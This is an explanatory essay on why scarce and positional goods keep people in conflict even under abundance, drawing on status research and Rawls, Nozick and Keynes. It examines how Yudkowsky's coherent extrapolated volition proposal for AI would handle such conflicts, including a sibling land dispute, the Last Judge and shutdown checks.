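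MacAskill and Moorhouse also look at how much billionaires give away now. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. The estimate of their giving, explained in Forethought's notes, starts from the roughly $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so they would account for $40–50 billion if they gave in proportion to their wealth.

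MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this is only weak evidence that people would stay selfish however rich they became. Billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and giving may make up 20–50% of what they spend. Some may give the rest away later. Billionaires also haven't been through anything like idealised reflection. But the figures count against the idea that wealth alone quickly turns people into philanthropists. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to spend a larger share of resources altruistically in future, but they don't think the argument gives strong grounds for expecting most resources to be spent that way.

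### Wants about the world at large

Even people who want nothing more for themselves can compete for resources. A commenter on Arbital's account of CEV accepts that enough resources would resolve conflicts among people who just want to live happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the world, and the commenter argues that these preferences almost inevitably conflict, because acting on any of them takes resources.

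Suppose Ada wants as much of the universe as possible left wild, and Ben wants it to contain as many happy people as possible. Neither wants anything for themselves, so they have a disagreement in attitude, not a conflict of interest. But each planet can go to only one of the two uses, so they would also disagree about any new planets they found.

The commenter's claim is too strong for modest preferences. If Ada wanted just one wild planet, or wanted nobody to go hungry, a rich civilisation could arrange it and leave Ben with almost as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a small fraction of all resources could almost fully satisfy many moral views. Sometimes the same resources can serve two views at once. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might both be pleased with a society whose members were blissful and wise.

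MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that the same resources could often satisfy two people who each want as much as possible of something very specific. In their example, Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods, so no single act of worship serves both. Either might find it easier to reach an agreement with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

### Copies, turns and separate territories

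Some goods stay scarce even when everyone's wants are modest, because extra resources don't produce a second one. A mediator might offer people a copy, a turn with the original, or a territory of their own, but whether the offer satisfies them depends on what they wanted the good for.

#### Particular places and original objects

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He can buy most of them, but museums keep some, and some owners are too attached to theirs to sell. If a second collector wanted them all too, no amount of money would satisfy both.

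A replica wouldn't satisfy a collector who wants a Roman coin, because a replica isn't Roman. We can test whether someone wants an original by asking how they would feel if they learned that somebody had swapped it for a perfect replica years ago. Someone who wouldn't mind wants something that looks like the coin, which a factory can make in any quantity. The collector would feel robbed, and he need not be making a mistake that reflection could correct, since he may know exactly how good the replica is.

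Ada might accept an identical plot a mile along the shore if all she wants is good soil for apples, but probably not if she wants the beach where her mother taught her to swim. She and Ben could each have the beach to themselves on alternate weeks, which would work for swimming but not for the orchard, because apple trees need the land all year. They could also divide the beach, which would satisfy someone who wants to be near the water, but not someone who wants the whole bay to look as it did in her childhood.

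The same problem could arise on a much larger scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that some groups might value our own solar system more than distant galaxies. Our solar system would stay scarce however many galaxies a civilisation settled.

#### Particular people's love and attention

Love isn't always a rival good. Ada and Ben's mother could love both of them, although spending an afternoon with one often meant being away from the other. Much longer lives would make time less scarce, and taking turns would satisfy anyone who just wanted her company. But taking turns wouldn't satisfy a man who wants to be a woman's only partner, because he would still have to share her.

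Copying people, if it were possible, would not settle every conflict over a partner. Suppose two men want to marry Clara, and she prefers the first. A perfect copy of Clara would also prefer the first man, and would have as much right as Clara to refuse the second. The copy could be altered to prefer the second man, but if he had wanted Clara to choose him, he would get only something that resembled what he wanted.

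#### Authority over shared decisions

Authority over shared decisions stays scarce even when resources are abundant. If Ada alone decides whether motorboats may use the lake, Ben doesn't, and a bigger lake wouldn't change that. If they vote on it with eight neighbours, each has a tenth of the votes, and one person's share can grow only if someone else's shrinks. Abundance may even make people fight harder for authority, since whoever governs a rich country usually controls more than whoever governs a poor one.

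Taking turns works well for many public offices, but not for decisions that the next person cannot reverse. If Ada drains the lake during her year in charge, Ben cannot choose to keep it during his.

Separate territories work when people mainly want to live under rules they like. One lake can allow motorboats and another can ban them. Separate lakes won't satisfy Ada if she thinks nobody should drive a motorboat anywhere, because her preference is about Ben's lake as well as her own. They also won't satisfy someone who wants power over particular people, if those people are free to move to the other lake. Francis and Charles each wanted Milan even though they already had large territories.

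#### Total resources, for wants without limit

Resources stay scarce, however abundant they are, when two people each value them in proportion to the amount they get. Suppose Ada wants as many years of bliss as possible, Ben wants as many galaxies as possible, and both value resources in this way. If they divide the universe equally, each gets half the value of having all of it, whether the universe is large or small. By contrast, someone who values *c* hectares of land at *c*/(*c* + 1) and gets half of 200 hectares has 99.5% of the value of owning all of it.

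Taking turns doesn't help if using a resource destroys it. Once Ada has burned a star's fuel to keep herself alive, Ben can have only what is left. Making copies doesn't help either, because another galaxy would take the same matter and energy that they both want. A simulation of owning a thousand galaxies would take much less of both, but it would satisfy Ben only if he wanted the feeling of owning them.

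Ben's reason for wanting the next galaxy still matters. If he has a use for it, he may find on reflection that at some point he would have enough. But if he wants it because another collector has more, giving everyone an extra galaxy would leave him as far behind as before.

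## The desire for status and relative standing

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in progressive countries would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years. He divided human needs into absolute needs, such as hunger, which people feel whatever anyone else has, and relative needs, which people feel only if satisfying those needs makes them superior to others. Keynes thought people might soon have enough to meet their absolute needs, but that relative needs might be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

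Fred Hirsch, another British economist, developed a similar idea into a theory in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He thought that people who have enough food, clothing and shelter start to want quiet suburbs, seaside cottages and senior jobs, which an economy cannot keep producing in greater numbers. He argued in the part of the book titled "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity" that no amount of growth can satisfy desires for distinction, exclusive access and leadership.

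Hirsch coined the term "positional good". Later writers mostly use it for goods whose worth depends on comparison with what others have, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that Hirsch used it more broadly, for any scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. Hirsch's sense includes a Rembrandt or a stretch of coast, which someone may want for its own sake and which is rival for reasons other than comparison.

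Hirsch described three things that can happen when too many people want a positional good. If anyone may use it, it gets crowded, as when a quiet suburb fills up. If it is for sale, the richest bidders get it, so a buyer whose income doubles is no closer to a seaside cottage if everybody else's income has doubled too. If it is a job, employers can raise their requirements. Suppose ten clerks want one promotion and all spend two years at night school to improve their chances. Only one of them gets it, as would have happened if none of them had studied.

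Tyssedal points out that a rat race can occur even if nobody in it cares about status. Clerks may compete for a senior job, for example, because each finds it more interesting.

### What happens when people care only about being ahead

If Ada and Ben cared only about their lead over each other, no boundary could be better than another for both of them, because their leads always add to zero. They would also react strangely to losing land. If the lake rose and took 1,000 square metres from each of them, neither would mind, because Ada's lead over Ben would not change. If it took 1,000 from Ada and 2,000 from Ben, Ada would be pleased.

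Most people who care about being ahead also care about what they have. Grolleau, Marciano and Mzoughi (2018), in *How status seeking may prevent Coasean bargaining*, model someone who values both. In a simple version of their model, a person values an outcome at

(what he has) − *k* × (what the other person has),

where *k* is between 0 and 1. If *k* is 0, he cares only about his own holding, and if *k* is 1, he cares only about the gap. In one of their examples, A has 10 and B has 20, and a deal would give A 30 and B 25. The deal changes its value to B from 20 − 10*k* to 25 − 30*k*, so he turns it down if *k* is more than 1/4, even though it would make him richer. Grolleau and colleagues report that some profitable business alliances have failed because the two chief executives could not decide who would get the top job.

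The same formula applies to the neighbour's gift of another 10,000 square metres to Ada and Ben. The new boundary gave Ada 3,500 more square metres but put her behind Ben, so she would reject it if her *k* was above about 0.54. If they split the gift equally instead, each would gain 5,000 × (1 − *k*), and both would be better off unless *k* was 1. People who care about rank can therefore still benefit from growth, as long as they also care about something else.

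### Zero-sum and win-lose competition

Drissen argues in *A Losing Game* that competition for positional goods is almost never zero-sum when the good's value to its holder is what matters, although philosophers and economists often call all such competition zero-sum. Suppose two people compete to lead a political party, and the winner has wanted the job all their life while the loser was only mildly interested. One of them must lose for the other to win, but the winner gains much more than the loser loses. Losses can also exceed gains. A rich family may get only a little prestige from a larger house, while the resulting rise in local prices forces a poorer family to move away.

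Drissen proposes calling these contests "win-lose". One person's gain always means a loss for someone else, but a gain of 5 might mean a loss of 1 or 10. Drissen allows that competition for pure status might be zero-sum, but thinks this idea is too abstract to be useful, because people get their status from something else, such as a house or a job.

Drissen is right about most real contests, and the difference affects how they can be settled. If Ada cares far more than Ben about having the larger part, she could offer him the jetty in exchange for it, and both might be happy. But two people who cared only about their lead over each other would have nothing to exchange. Asking how much of a dispute is about pure status is therefore still useful, even if nobody can measure it exactly.

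The kind of standing people want also matters. In *Relative Preferences*, the legal scholar Richard McAdams lists several kinds, which differ in whether everyone in a group can have them.

| What each person wants | Can everyone have it? |
|---|---|
| To rank highest | Only if they all tie |
| To be as far ahead of the others as possible | No |
| Not to rank last | Only if there is a tie for last place |
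| To have at least an average amount | Yes, if all have the same |

Ada and Ben conflict over the larger part because each wants more than the other. If each wanted only to have at least as much as the other, an equal division would satisfy both.

### How many people care about their position?

The best-known evidence comes from a survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, *Is More Always Better?* (1998). They asked 257 faculty, students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. Respondents could earn $50,000 a year while other people earned $25,000, or earn $100,000 while other people earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half of the income they could have had in order to earn more than others. Respondents cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about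 their position in holiday time.

Public health researchers are not typical of the population, but later surveys have used broader samples. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany. Respondents could choose €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, choose €4,000 while others had €6,000, or say they had no preference. For income, 32.8% chose the world where they had less money but were ahead. The equivalent figure was 25.3% for working hours and 16.4% for debt. Children's intelligence was the only item for which more people chose the higher position than the higher amount. Those who chose position preferred their child to have an IQ of 100 when other children averaged 90, rather than 110 when others averaged 120.

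By the formula above, someone who chooses €3,000 must have a *k* of more than 1/4. The Harvard question required a *k* of more than 2/7, which is only slightly higher. The lower share in Germany may partly reflect the "no preference" option and the different sample.

Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson found in 2007 that people in Sweden cared a lot about their relative position in income and cars, but not in leisure and car safety. (The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes this result and several others.) These differences between goods are a matter of degree. An earlier study by Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*, found that relative position matters even for holidays and insurance, and that the absolute amount matters even for cars and housing.

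People in poorer countries may care less about position. *Positional Concerns among the Poor* (2014) reports little concern about position in urban Ethiopia, whichever group people compared themselves with. This fits Hirsch's view that people turn to positional goods after meeting more basic needs, but Ethiopia and Sweden differ in many ways besides income.

All these surveys rely on hypothetical choices, and a respondent may choose the world where they rank higher without wanting rank for its own sake. Respondents are told that prices are the same in both worlds, but they might still worry that richer people would outbid them for a good flat. Parents might want their child to be cleverer than others because universities have a limited number of places.

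Behringer and colleagues tested other explanations and found that people who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the higher position. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of comparison raised the chance by about 4 percentage points, both for income and for children's IQ. This hardly changed when the researchers controlled for satisfaction with income and leisure, belief in hard work, and views about economic growth and the environment. So comparison seems to be part of the explanation, but people might compare themselves with others because they expect to compete with them for something else.

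### Races that leave everyone where they were

Reflection could help people see when their efforts to get ahead cancel out. Suppose Ada and Ben care about who has the better garden, and each could spend ten extra hours a week on their own. Being ahead adds 15 points to a person's score, being behind subtracts 15, and being level adds nothing. Working the extra hours subtracts 10. In each box below, Ada's score comes first.

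| | Ben rests | Ben works |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada rests** | 0, 0 | −15, 5 |
| **Ada works** | 5, −15 | −10, −10 |

Whatever Ben does, Ada scores 5 more by working, and the same is true of Ben. So both work, neither gets ahead, and each scores −10 when both could have rested and scored 0. Understanding this doesn't solve the problem, because each would still gain by working while the other rested, so they need an agreement that both can trust.

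Obst (*Keeping Up by Working More*, 2025) looked for this pattern in people's choices about work. He asked 154 students at a German university to choose for an imaginary future relative who earned €26,000 a year for a 35-hour week. The relative could have either €4,000 more or five fewer hours a week. When the students chose for the relative alone, knowing that half of his peers would take the money and half would take the time, 47% of those with a preference took the money. When their choice applied to the relative and all his peers, so that nobody could get ahead, only 36% did.

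The students who had shown more concern for status in a separate question changed their answers more. Among them, the share taking the money fell from 50% to 29%. Among the others it fell by only 7 percentage points, which could have been chance. Obst also told the students what the extra money would be for. Position made a difference when the money was for clothes, food, education, health or pensions, but not when it was for jewellery. He found no evidence that position mattered more for things other people could easily see, so the students may have cared about more than showing off.

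The participants were a small group of students making hypothetical choices. Obst notes that answers to hypothetical questions about working hours have matched people's real choices in other research, but he thinks it would be premature to base policy on his results.

Even if Ada and Ben agree to rest, they don't settle who ranks higher. The points for standing add to zero in every box of the table, so they save only the work by resting. If neither of them valued their time, they would have no reason to stop. One of them might also prefer to compete. If Ada is the faster gardener and gets ahead when both work, she scores 15 − 10 = 5, compared with 0 if they both rest, so she would turn down the agreement.

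People outside a race may also want it to continue. Henderson's *Some status games are worth playing* discusses the economist Roger Congleton's work on this subject. Two scientists racing to develop a vaccine may both worry about who finishes first, but patients benefit from their rivalry.

### Wanting status for the sake of something else

People sometimes want status only because it helps them get other things. Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite described such a case in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth* (1992). Nobody in their model cares about rank for its own sake, but richer people can marry richer partners, so families save more than they otherwise would to improve their children's prospects. The model also allows a custom in which people marry according to inherited rank. Extra wealth then doesn't improve a child's match, so families have less reason to save.

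If people in the first society reflected on why they wanted to be richer than their neighbours, they would find that they wanted good marriages. They could then stop caring about wealth rankings if the custom changed. But two people might still want to marry the same person, so a conflict over a partner would replace the conflict over status.

The blog post *The Economics of Social Status* similarly treats status in general as something people exchange for money, favours, sex or information. It jokes that nobody plays status games in heaven, because souls don't need any of these things. If people wanted status only for what they could exchange it for, abundance would remove much of the competition for it. But people can come to want a means for its own sake, like Regan's artist, and Ben's wish to outdo Ada may have outlasted its original purpose in the same way.

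Some people want status because they expect it to make them happy. Reflection would remove this desire if the expectation were false, but it may be partly true. Erzo Luttmer found in 2005 that people tend to be less happy when their neighbours earn more. People are more likely to be wrong about how long the pleasure of rising in status will last. Someone who moves to a richer street will have richer neighbours, and may soon feel no better off than before.

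### Wanting to be the best

Some people would still want to be the best after thinking it over. Keynes expected that once wealth mattered less to society, people would consider the love of money as a possession "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". That is plausible for hoarding money, but much less so for a tennis player's ambition to win Wimbledon. She may know that winning won't make her happier for long, that it will deprive her rivals of the title, and that she could have a pleasant life without it, and still not be ashamed of her ambition.

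A tennis player who wants to rank first might really want to play well, and use winning as a measure. One can test this by imagining that all her rivals get worse while her own play stays the same. If winning would then give her no satisfaction, she wants to be good at tennis more than she wants to rank first, and any number of players can be good at tennis. But she might also want to beat her rivals when they are at their best. Only one person can win the final, so that ambition would still conflict with her opponent's.

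Ada can ask herself the same kind of question about the plot. Would she be at all pleased if the lake flooded part of Ben's land but not hers? If so, she wants to be ahead of him, and she might decide that a little rivalry with her brother is one of the pleasures of her life.

### Rawls on envy

Rawls's veil of ignorance would hide from Ada which sibling she is. In *A Theory of Justice*, he also assumed that rational people don't suffer from envy, meaning that they wouldn't accept a loss just so that others would have less too. Nor are they upset to learn that others have more, as long as the gap isn't too large and they don't think injustice caused it. One of his reasons was that envy tends to make everyone worse off. If Ada would burn her own trees to see Ben lose his house, and he would do the same to her, they could lose both.

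Rawls assumed this in order to work out principles of justice, not because he had found that people would want it after reflection. He later asked whether a society built on his principles would produce so much envy that it became unstable. Showing that a motive harms a group also doesn't show that each person who has it is making a mistake. In the gardening race, Ada does better by working, whether or not Ben does, although both are worse off when they both work.

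Envy is also only one form of the desire for status. McAdams argues that economists' focus on envy has held back the study of other relative wants. Grolleau and colleagues distinguish an envious person, who has less and wants to close the gap, from a status seeker, who may already have more and want to stay ahead. Rawls noticed that some people begrudge others the chance to catch up with them, and he counted this as a vice too. But someone who likes being ahead may disagree, and it is hard to see what fact would persuade them. A further question is whether to count such wishes when combining people's wishes.

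Rawls also made an exception for self-respect, which he treated as perhaps the most important good. He thought envy was excusable if someone had so much less than others that it damaged their sense of their own worth. So by his account, a rational person can care about their standing up to a point. This desire is easier to satisfy than Ada's wish for the larger part, because everyone can have enough standing to respect themselves.

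### Can everyone be best at something?

One way to give more people status is to have more kinds of success, as Robert Nozick suggested in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people judge how good they are at something by comparing themselves with others. In his example, a man in an isolated mountain village can make 15 basketball shots out of 150, while everyone else can make only one. He thinks he is very good until a professional player arrives. Nozick concluded that making people equal in one respect would only lead them to compare themselves in another. He thought it was more promising for a society to have no common view of which qualities matter most, so that each person could find something they did well and some others valued.

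Will Wilkinson has made a similar proposal, which Farrell (2006) discusses in *Class, Flatus, Parties*. Wilkinson accepts that only ten percent of people can be in the top ten percent of any one ranking, but thinks people can keep inventing new rankings. According to an essay published by the Cato Institute, punk rockers already compete to be authentic, environmentalists to consume less, and economics professors to publish in journals that hardly anyone else reads. A reply to Farrell, also published by the Cato Institute, describes the quarterback of a champion high-school team in a football-obsessed Texas town. He knows that the professional quarterback Peyton Manning is better, richer and more famous, but it doesn't bother him, because they are never in the same room.

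Markets may create such rankings without anyone planning to. In *Polycentric status contests* (2026), the economist Vlad Tarko models how suppliers respond when people will pay more for positional goods. He concludes that markets tend to break up the most harmful status hierarchies into competing ones, and to turn damaging contests into more useful ones. He argues that governments, by contrast, often protect a single dominant hierarchy. His conclusion about markets is a reason to hope for many rankings, but whether those rankings satisfy people depends on what kind of status they want.

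Suppose Ada grows better apples than Ben, and he builds better boats. Their neighbours score them out of ten on each skill. Ada thinks apples should count for 80% of a person's standing, and Ben thinks the same about boats.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 9 | 4 |
| Boats | 3 | 9 |
| Overall, by Ada's weighting | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Overall, by Ben's weighting | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Overall, if both count equally | 6.0 | 6.5 |

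If each of them cares only about their own weighting of apples and boats, both can be proud of coming first. If both care what the neighbours think, and the neighbours count apples and boats equally, only Ben comes first. Adding a third skill could change who leads, but one of them would still be behind unless they tied. The blog post *Six Struggles Surrounding Status* similarly describes status as a weighted average of many admired qualities, with weights on which a community broadly agrees. When people agree on the weights, the separate rankings combine into one overall ranking, however many there are.

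People could also care about status in a less demanding way. *A Social-Status Rationale for Repugnant and Protected Market Transactions* (Harless and Pancs, 2018) models people who lose status only if somebody else surpasses them in every good. Two rankings can then be enough for everyone in a village to keep their status. Suppose the best of ten neighbours at growing apples is the worst at building boats, the second best is the second worst, and so on. Nobody is behind anyone else at both, so all ten keep their status, including the two in the middle who aren't especially good at either. But if the same people tend to be good at everything, somebody may be worse than a neighbour at both and lose status.

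Creating more rankings works best for people who want to be good at something others value, or to avoid being behind in everything. It can also help people who want to come first in a small group, provided they don't compare themselves with outsiders and don't all choose the same contest. It cannot satisfy two people who both want to be highest overall, because each would try to win any new contest too.

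Plutarch tells a story, quoted by Grolleau and colleagues, about Julius Caesar passing through a poor village in the Alps. When his companions joked about whether the villagers had rivalries over who came first, Caesar answered seriously that he would rather be the first man there than the second man in Rome. He later fought a civil war to become the first man in Rome, although his remark suggests that he would have been easy to satisfy, since there are plenty of villages.

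## What coherent extrapolated volition does with conflicting wishes

Julius Caesar and his rivals each wanted to be the first man in Rome, and might well have still wanted it after reflection. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would act on people's extrapolated wishes where they agree, and mostly do nothing where they disagree. But when people want the same scarce thing, doing nothing can also determine who gets it.

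### The definition, phrase by phrase

Yudkowsky defines CEV in one long sentence and then explains each phrase. The phrases apply to Ada and Ben's dispute over the last strip of shore as follows.

| Phrase | What it means | Effect on the dispute over the strip |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | People have the relevant facts | None, since Ada and Ben already agree on the facts |
| "Thought faster" | People find better ways to get what they want | They might find a cleverer boundary, but not a second strip |
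| "Were more the people we wished we were" | Wants that people would disown lose their force | Ends the dispute if Ada or Ben would rather not want the strip |
| "Had grown up farther together" | People develop in one another's company | Might make Ada and Ben care more about each other |
| "Converges rather than diverges" | The AI leaves options open where it cannot predict what people would decide | Postpones the decision |
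| "Cohere rather than interfere" | The AI acts only on wishes that support one another | Stops the AI from giving the strip to either of them |
| "Extrapolated as we wish" | People choose which of their desires should count | Ben could leave out his desire to beat Ada, if he wanted to |
| "Interpreted as we wish" | The AI can rewrite or replace the whole procedure | Could bring in a rule for dividing the land |

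If Ben became more the person he wishes he were, he might stop wanting the larger part, but he would probably still want the strip, because few people are ashamed of wanting a beach. Yudkowsky also uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wishes to that person today, and he wants distant wishes to count for less as reasons for the AI to make something happen. If only a saintly version of Ben would give up the strip, the AI would have a weak reason to take it from the actual Ben.

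"Had grown up farther together" means that the AI would model people living and arguing with one another, rather than each reflecting alone, partly to capture the social influences that make them nicer. Decades of modelled family life might make Ada fond enough of Ben to let him have the strip. But Ada and Ben have already grown up together, and that may be how they came to compete. Yudkowsky allows that people might want the AI to ignore some social influences. Siblings who regretted their rivalry could ask it to ignore whatever made the rivalry worse, but siblings who enjoyed it presumably wouldn't.

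### How much agreement the AI needs

For Yudkowsky, coherence means that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and no strong disagreement counters them, so CEV is not a majority vote. A wish counts for more if people feel strongly about it or have a settled philosophy behind it, and for less if it is "muddled", meaning that it contradicts itself. For example, someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't get one, has a muddled wish about bananas.

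In Yudkowsky's example, 60% of humanity has a minor, muddled preference, and 10% has a strong, clear preference that might counter it. He gives no formula for weighing the two. If the AI simply multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the 10% would need a preference at least six times as strong to counter the 60%.

Arbital applies the same idea to cruelty to animals. In a world with superintelligent AI, few people would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group who strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. The page compares this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different ethical theories each have limited influence and can use much of it on the decisions that matter most to them.

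Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. He imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

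This caution makes sense if the AI might be wrong about what people want. But in a conflict of interest, it lets each side easily block the other. Yudkowsky doesn't say how much stronger Ben's wish for the strip would have to be to override Ada's, but he says countering coherence should be easier than creating it. So the AI would probably give the strip to neither of them.

He also suggests a reason why people's wishes might add up. Hatreds tend to cancel out, since Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes supported each other. This may be true of love and hatred, but Ada's and Ben's wishes for the strip cancel out even though they don't hate each other.

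### Dennis, who wants to own the world

Some people object that whatever goals the programmers give an AI, somebody could call them unfair. For example, a man called Dennis might think that fairness requires that he own the world. Yudkowsky replies by asking the objectors what he should do about Dennis, but he will delete the adviser's own name from any advice before reading it. If Dennis writes "Give the world to Dennis", the programmers will see only "Give the world to", so the advice won't help him. Even a completely selfish adviser who cannot replace Dennis's name with his own does best to recommend ignoring such demands.

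This resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance, except that Rawls keeps people from knowing who they are, while Yudkowsky deletes their names from their advice. Dennis still knows that he is Dennis, and he wants the world as much as before. If he could build his own AI, he would have it give him the world. So deleting names lets fair-minded programmers filter out his demand, but it doesn't show Dennis that he has made a mistake.

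Dennis could try to get round the filter by recommending that the world go to the tallest man born in his village in a certain week. The programmers could delete that too, but it is harder to filter out a principle that suits many people. If Ada and Ben each wrote to the programmers to ask for the strip, their letters would be the same once the names were deleted. Ben might then write that land should go to whoever values it most, and Ada that everyone should have an equal chance. Each would be proposing a principle that favours them without naming anyone.

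The programmers would delete names only from advice about how to build the AI. Once the AI was running, it would extrapolate everybody's wishes, including Ada's wish to have the strip herself. Yudkowsky expects the programmers to keep questions about who gets what out of the initial design, such as whether France or Germany gets Alsace-Lorraine, or who becomes ruler of Australia. Presumably they would also leave out whether Francis or Charles gets Milan.

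### Why not give each person a separate wish?

An AI could instead extrapolate each person's wishes separately and carry them out within that person's own domain. Yudkowsky thinks this could make sense as a final arrangement, but not as a starting point.

His main reason is that people could never undo it. A collective process could later decide to give everyone a separate domain, but separate processes would have no way to rewrite the rules between them, so everyone would have to live forever with any mistake the programmers made in those rules. The rules could allow changes by unanimous agreement, but anyone who benefited from a mistake could then refuse to correct it. However, a collective process will give people separate domains only if enough of them want it to, which may not reassure a minority.

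The programmers would also have to decide who counts as an individual. Yudkowsky worries that if an AI extrapolated a six-month-old baby's wishes in isolation, it might not find any wish to grow into a human adult, even though parents want that for their babies.

A more basic difficulty for Ada and Ben is that the AI cannot carry out their wishes in separate domains until somebody draws the boundary between those domains, and that boundary is what they are arguing about.

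Christian Rovner, whose questions Yudkowsky answers in the paper, was uncomfortable with letting a majority coerce people. He wanted minorities to have power over themselves, but not over others. Yudkowsky admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to propose a design that allows coercion. But he wasn't sure it is correct, and didn't want to make that choice for all of humanity.

### Leaving conflicts alone

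According to Arbital, an AI should ignore the areas where people's extrapolated wishes don't cohere, such as pizza toppings. If people's wishes didn't seem to cohere about anything, even not being turned into paperclips, the programmers should suspect that they had chosen a silly way to extrapolate them.

Leaving people alone works for toppings because Ben can have anchovies on his pizza without putting any on Ada's. But if they had to share one pizza with one topping, they might argue until one of them gave in or both went hungry.

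Arbital also discusses a case more like the shared pizza, in which two people ask a helper for juice and the helper can bring only one kind. The helper should bring a kind they would both like, if there is one. Otherwise the helper should find a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and "flip a coin or something to decide who wins". This is sensible, but it isn't the same as leaving the matter alone, because the helper decided to toss a coin without the two people's agreement, since bringing no juice would have been worse for both of them.

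When people want a rival good, leaving them alone favours whoever already holds or can seize it. *The Bedrock of Fairness* (Yudkowsky 2008) is a dialogue about three people who find a pie in a forest. Yancy wants equal shares, Zaire wants half, and Xannon wants a solution that all three can accept. A reader, Zubon, commented that he had expected Zaire to take half the pie while the other two were talking, which an AI that waited for all three to agree would have allowed.

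The AI could at least stop people from using force. Ada and Ben would both hate to fight on the beach, so their wishes agree about that. But the effect of banning force depends on who has the strip when the ban begins. The outcomes below assume that the strip is still worth 1 to Ada and 3 to Ben.

| Situation | Ada gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ben has already fenced off the strip | 0 | 3 |
| Ada has already planted trees on it | 1 | 0 |
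| Neither has it, and the AI stops both from taking it | 0 | 0 |
| They toss a coin for it (average result) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If neither has the strip, a coin toss is better for both of them than leaving it empty, so their wishes agree on something the AI could do. But if Ben has already put up a fence, a coin toss would leave him 1.5 worse off on average, so he would refuse. Ada would refuse too if she had already planted her trees. Their agreement on a fair procedure may therefore depend on whether one of them already has the strip.

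In practice, the law would probably determine who owns the strip, and an AI that left the matter alone would in effect uphold that law. This may be a good policy, but it isn't neutral. A commenter on Arbital's page imagines becoming dictator of the world and trying to be fair. The commenter could divide all resources equally or do nothing, and thinks people could justifiably object to either.

### If most people turned out to be selfish

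Yudkowsky considers a case in which only 20% of people, once extrapolated, would care about being nice. The other 80% wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might vote to let anyone with computing power use it however they liked, even to create and torture innocent conscious beings. The victims couldn't vote against this because they wouldn't exist yet. The 80% might also vote to take away the other 20%'s votes.

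Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility, but he refuses to rule it out by writing a bill of rights into the initial design. He thinks that would amount to taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He would let the programmers turn the AI off before they made it irrevocable. They might appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no. If the answer was no, they could try another way of extrapolating people's wishes. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, because programmers who kept trying until they liked the result would be choosing it themselves.

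Arbital calls this the "selfish bastards" problem and supposes that 90% of people are selfish. In its example, they would let people own artificial conscious beings as slaves, as long as they could be among the owners. Giving more weight to strong feelings wouldn't help, because the majority would enjoy their power enough to outweigh even a strong objection from the minority. The page suggests a three-stage check.

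1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes and works out what they would have it do. It then extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, who can only accept or reject the whole result.
2. If the contributors reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone's wishes again. This time it leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on the new result.
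3. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

In 2004, Yudkowsky relied on someone outside the process to stop a selfish majority. The later proposal also tries to correct the result itself by leaving out the most ruthless parts of people. Arbital defends this as poetic justice, since someone who would ignore everybody else has little reason to complain when others ignore him. The contributors get a veto that nobody else has, but they cannot rewrite the result in their own favour. They are supposed to reject it only if it is too horrible to allow, not because they hope for something better.

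None of this would help much with Ada and Ben. The second stage removes the parts of people that give no weight to others, but neither Ada nor Ben would ignore the other's welfare even with unchecked power, so their wishes would stay as they were. They have a conflict because each gives the other some weight, but not enough.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because its only standard of correctness is what people would want. They would require an AI to be accurate, honest and lawful even if people's extrapolated wishes conflicted with those limits. By lawfulness, they mainly mean supporting rules that apply predictably and to everyone alike.

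An AI with these limits wouldn't help Ben bribe a surveyor to move the boundary. But a predictable law could give the strip to either sibling, and it could also allow slavery. Most people would want to add a limit that forbids slavery, but the more limits the programmers add, the more they have to rely on their own moral judgement, which Yudkowsky was trying to avoid.

### Does CEV assume that people will agree?

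In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) object to CEV as a way of thinking about AI. They say it suggests that all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that our best selves would reject.

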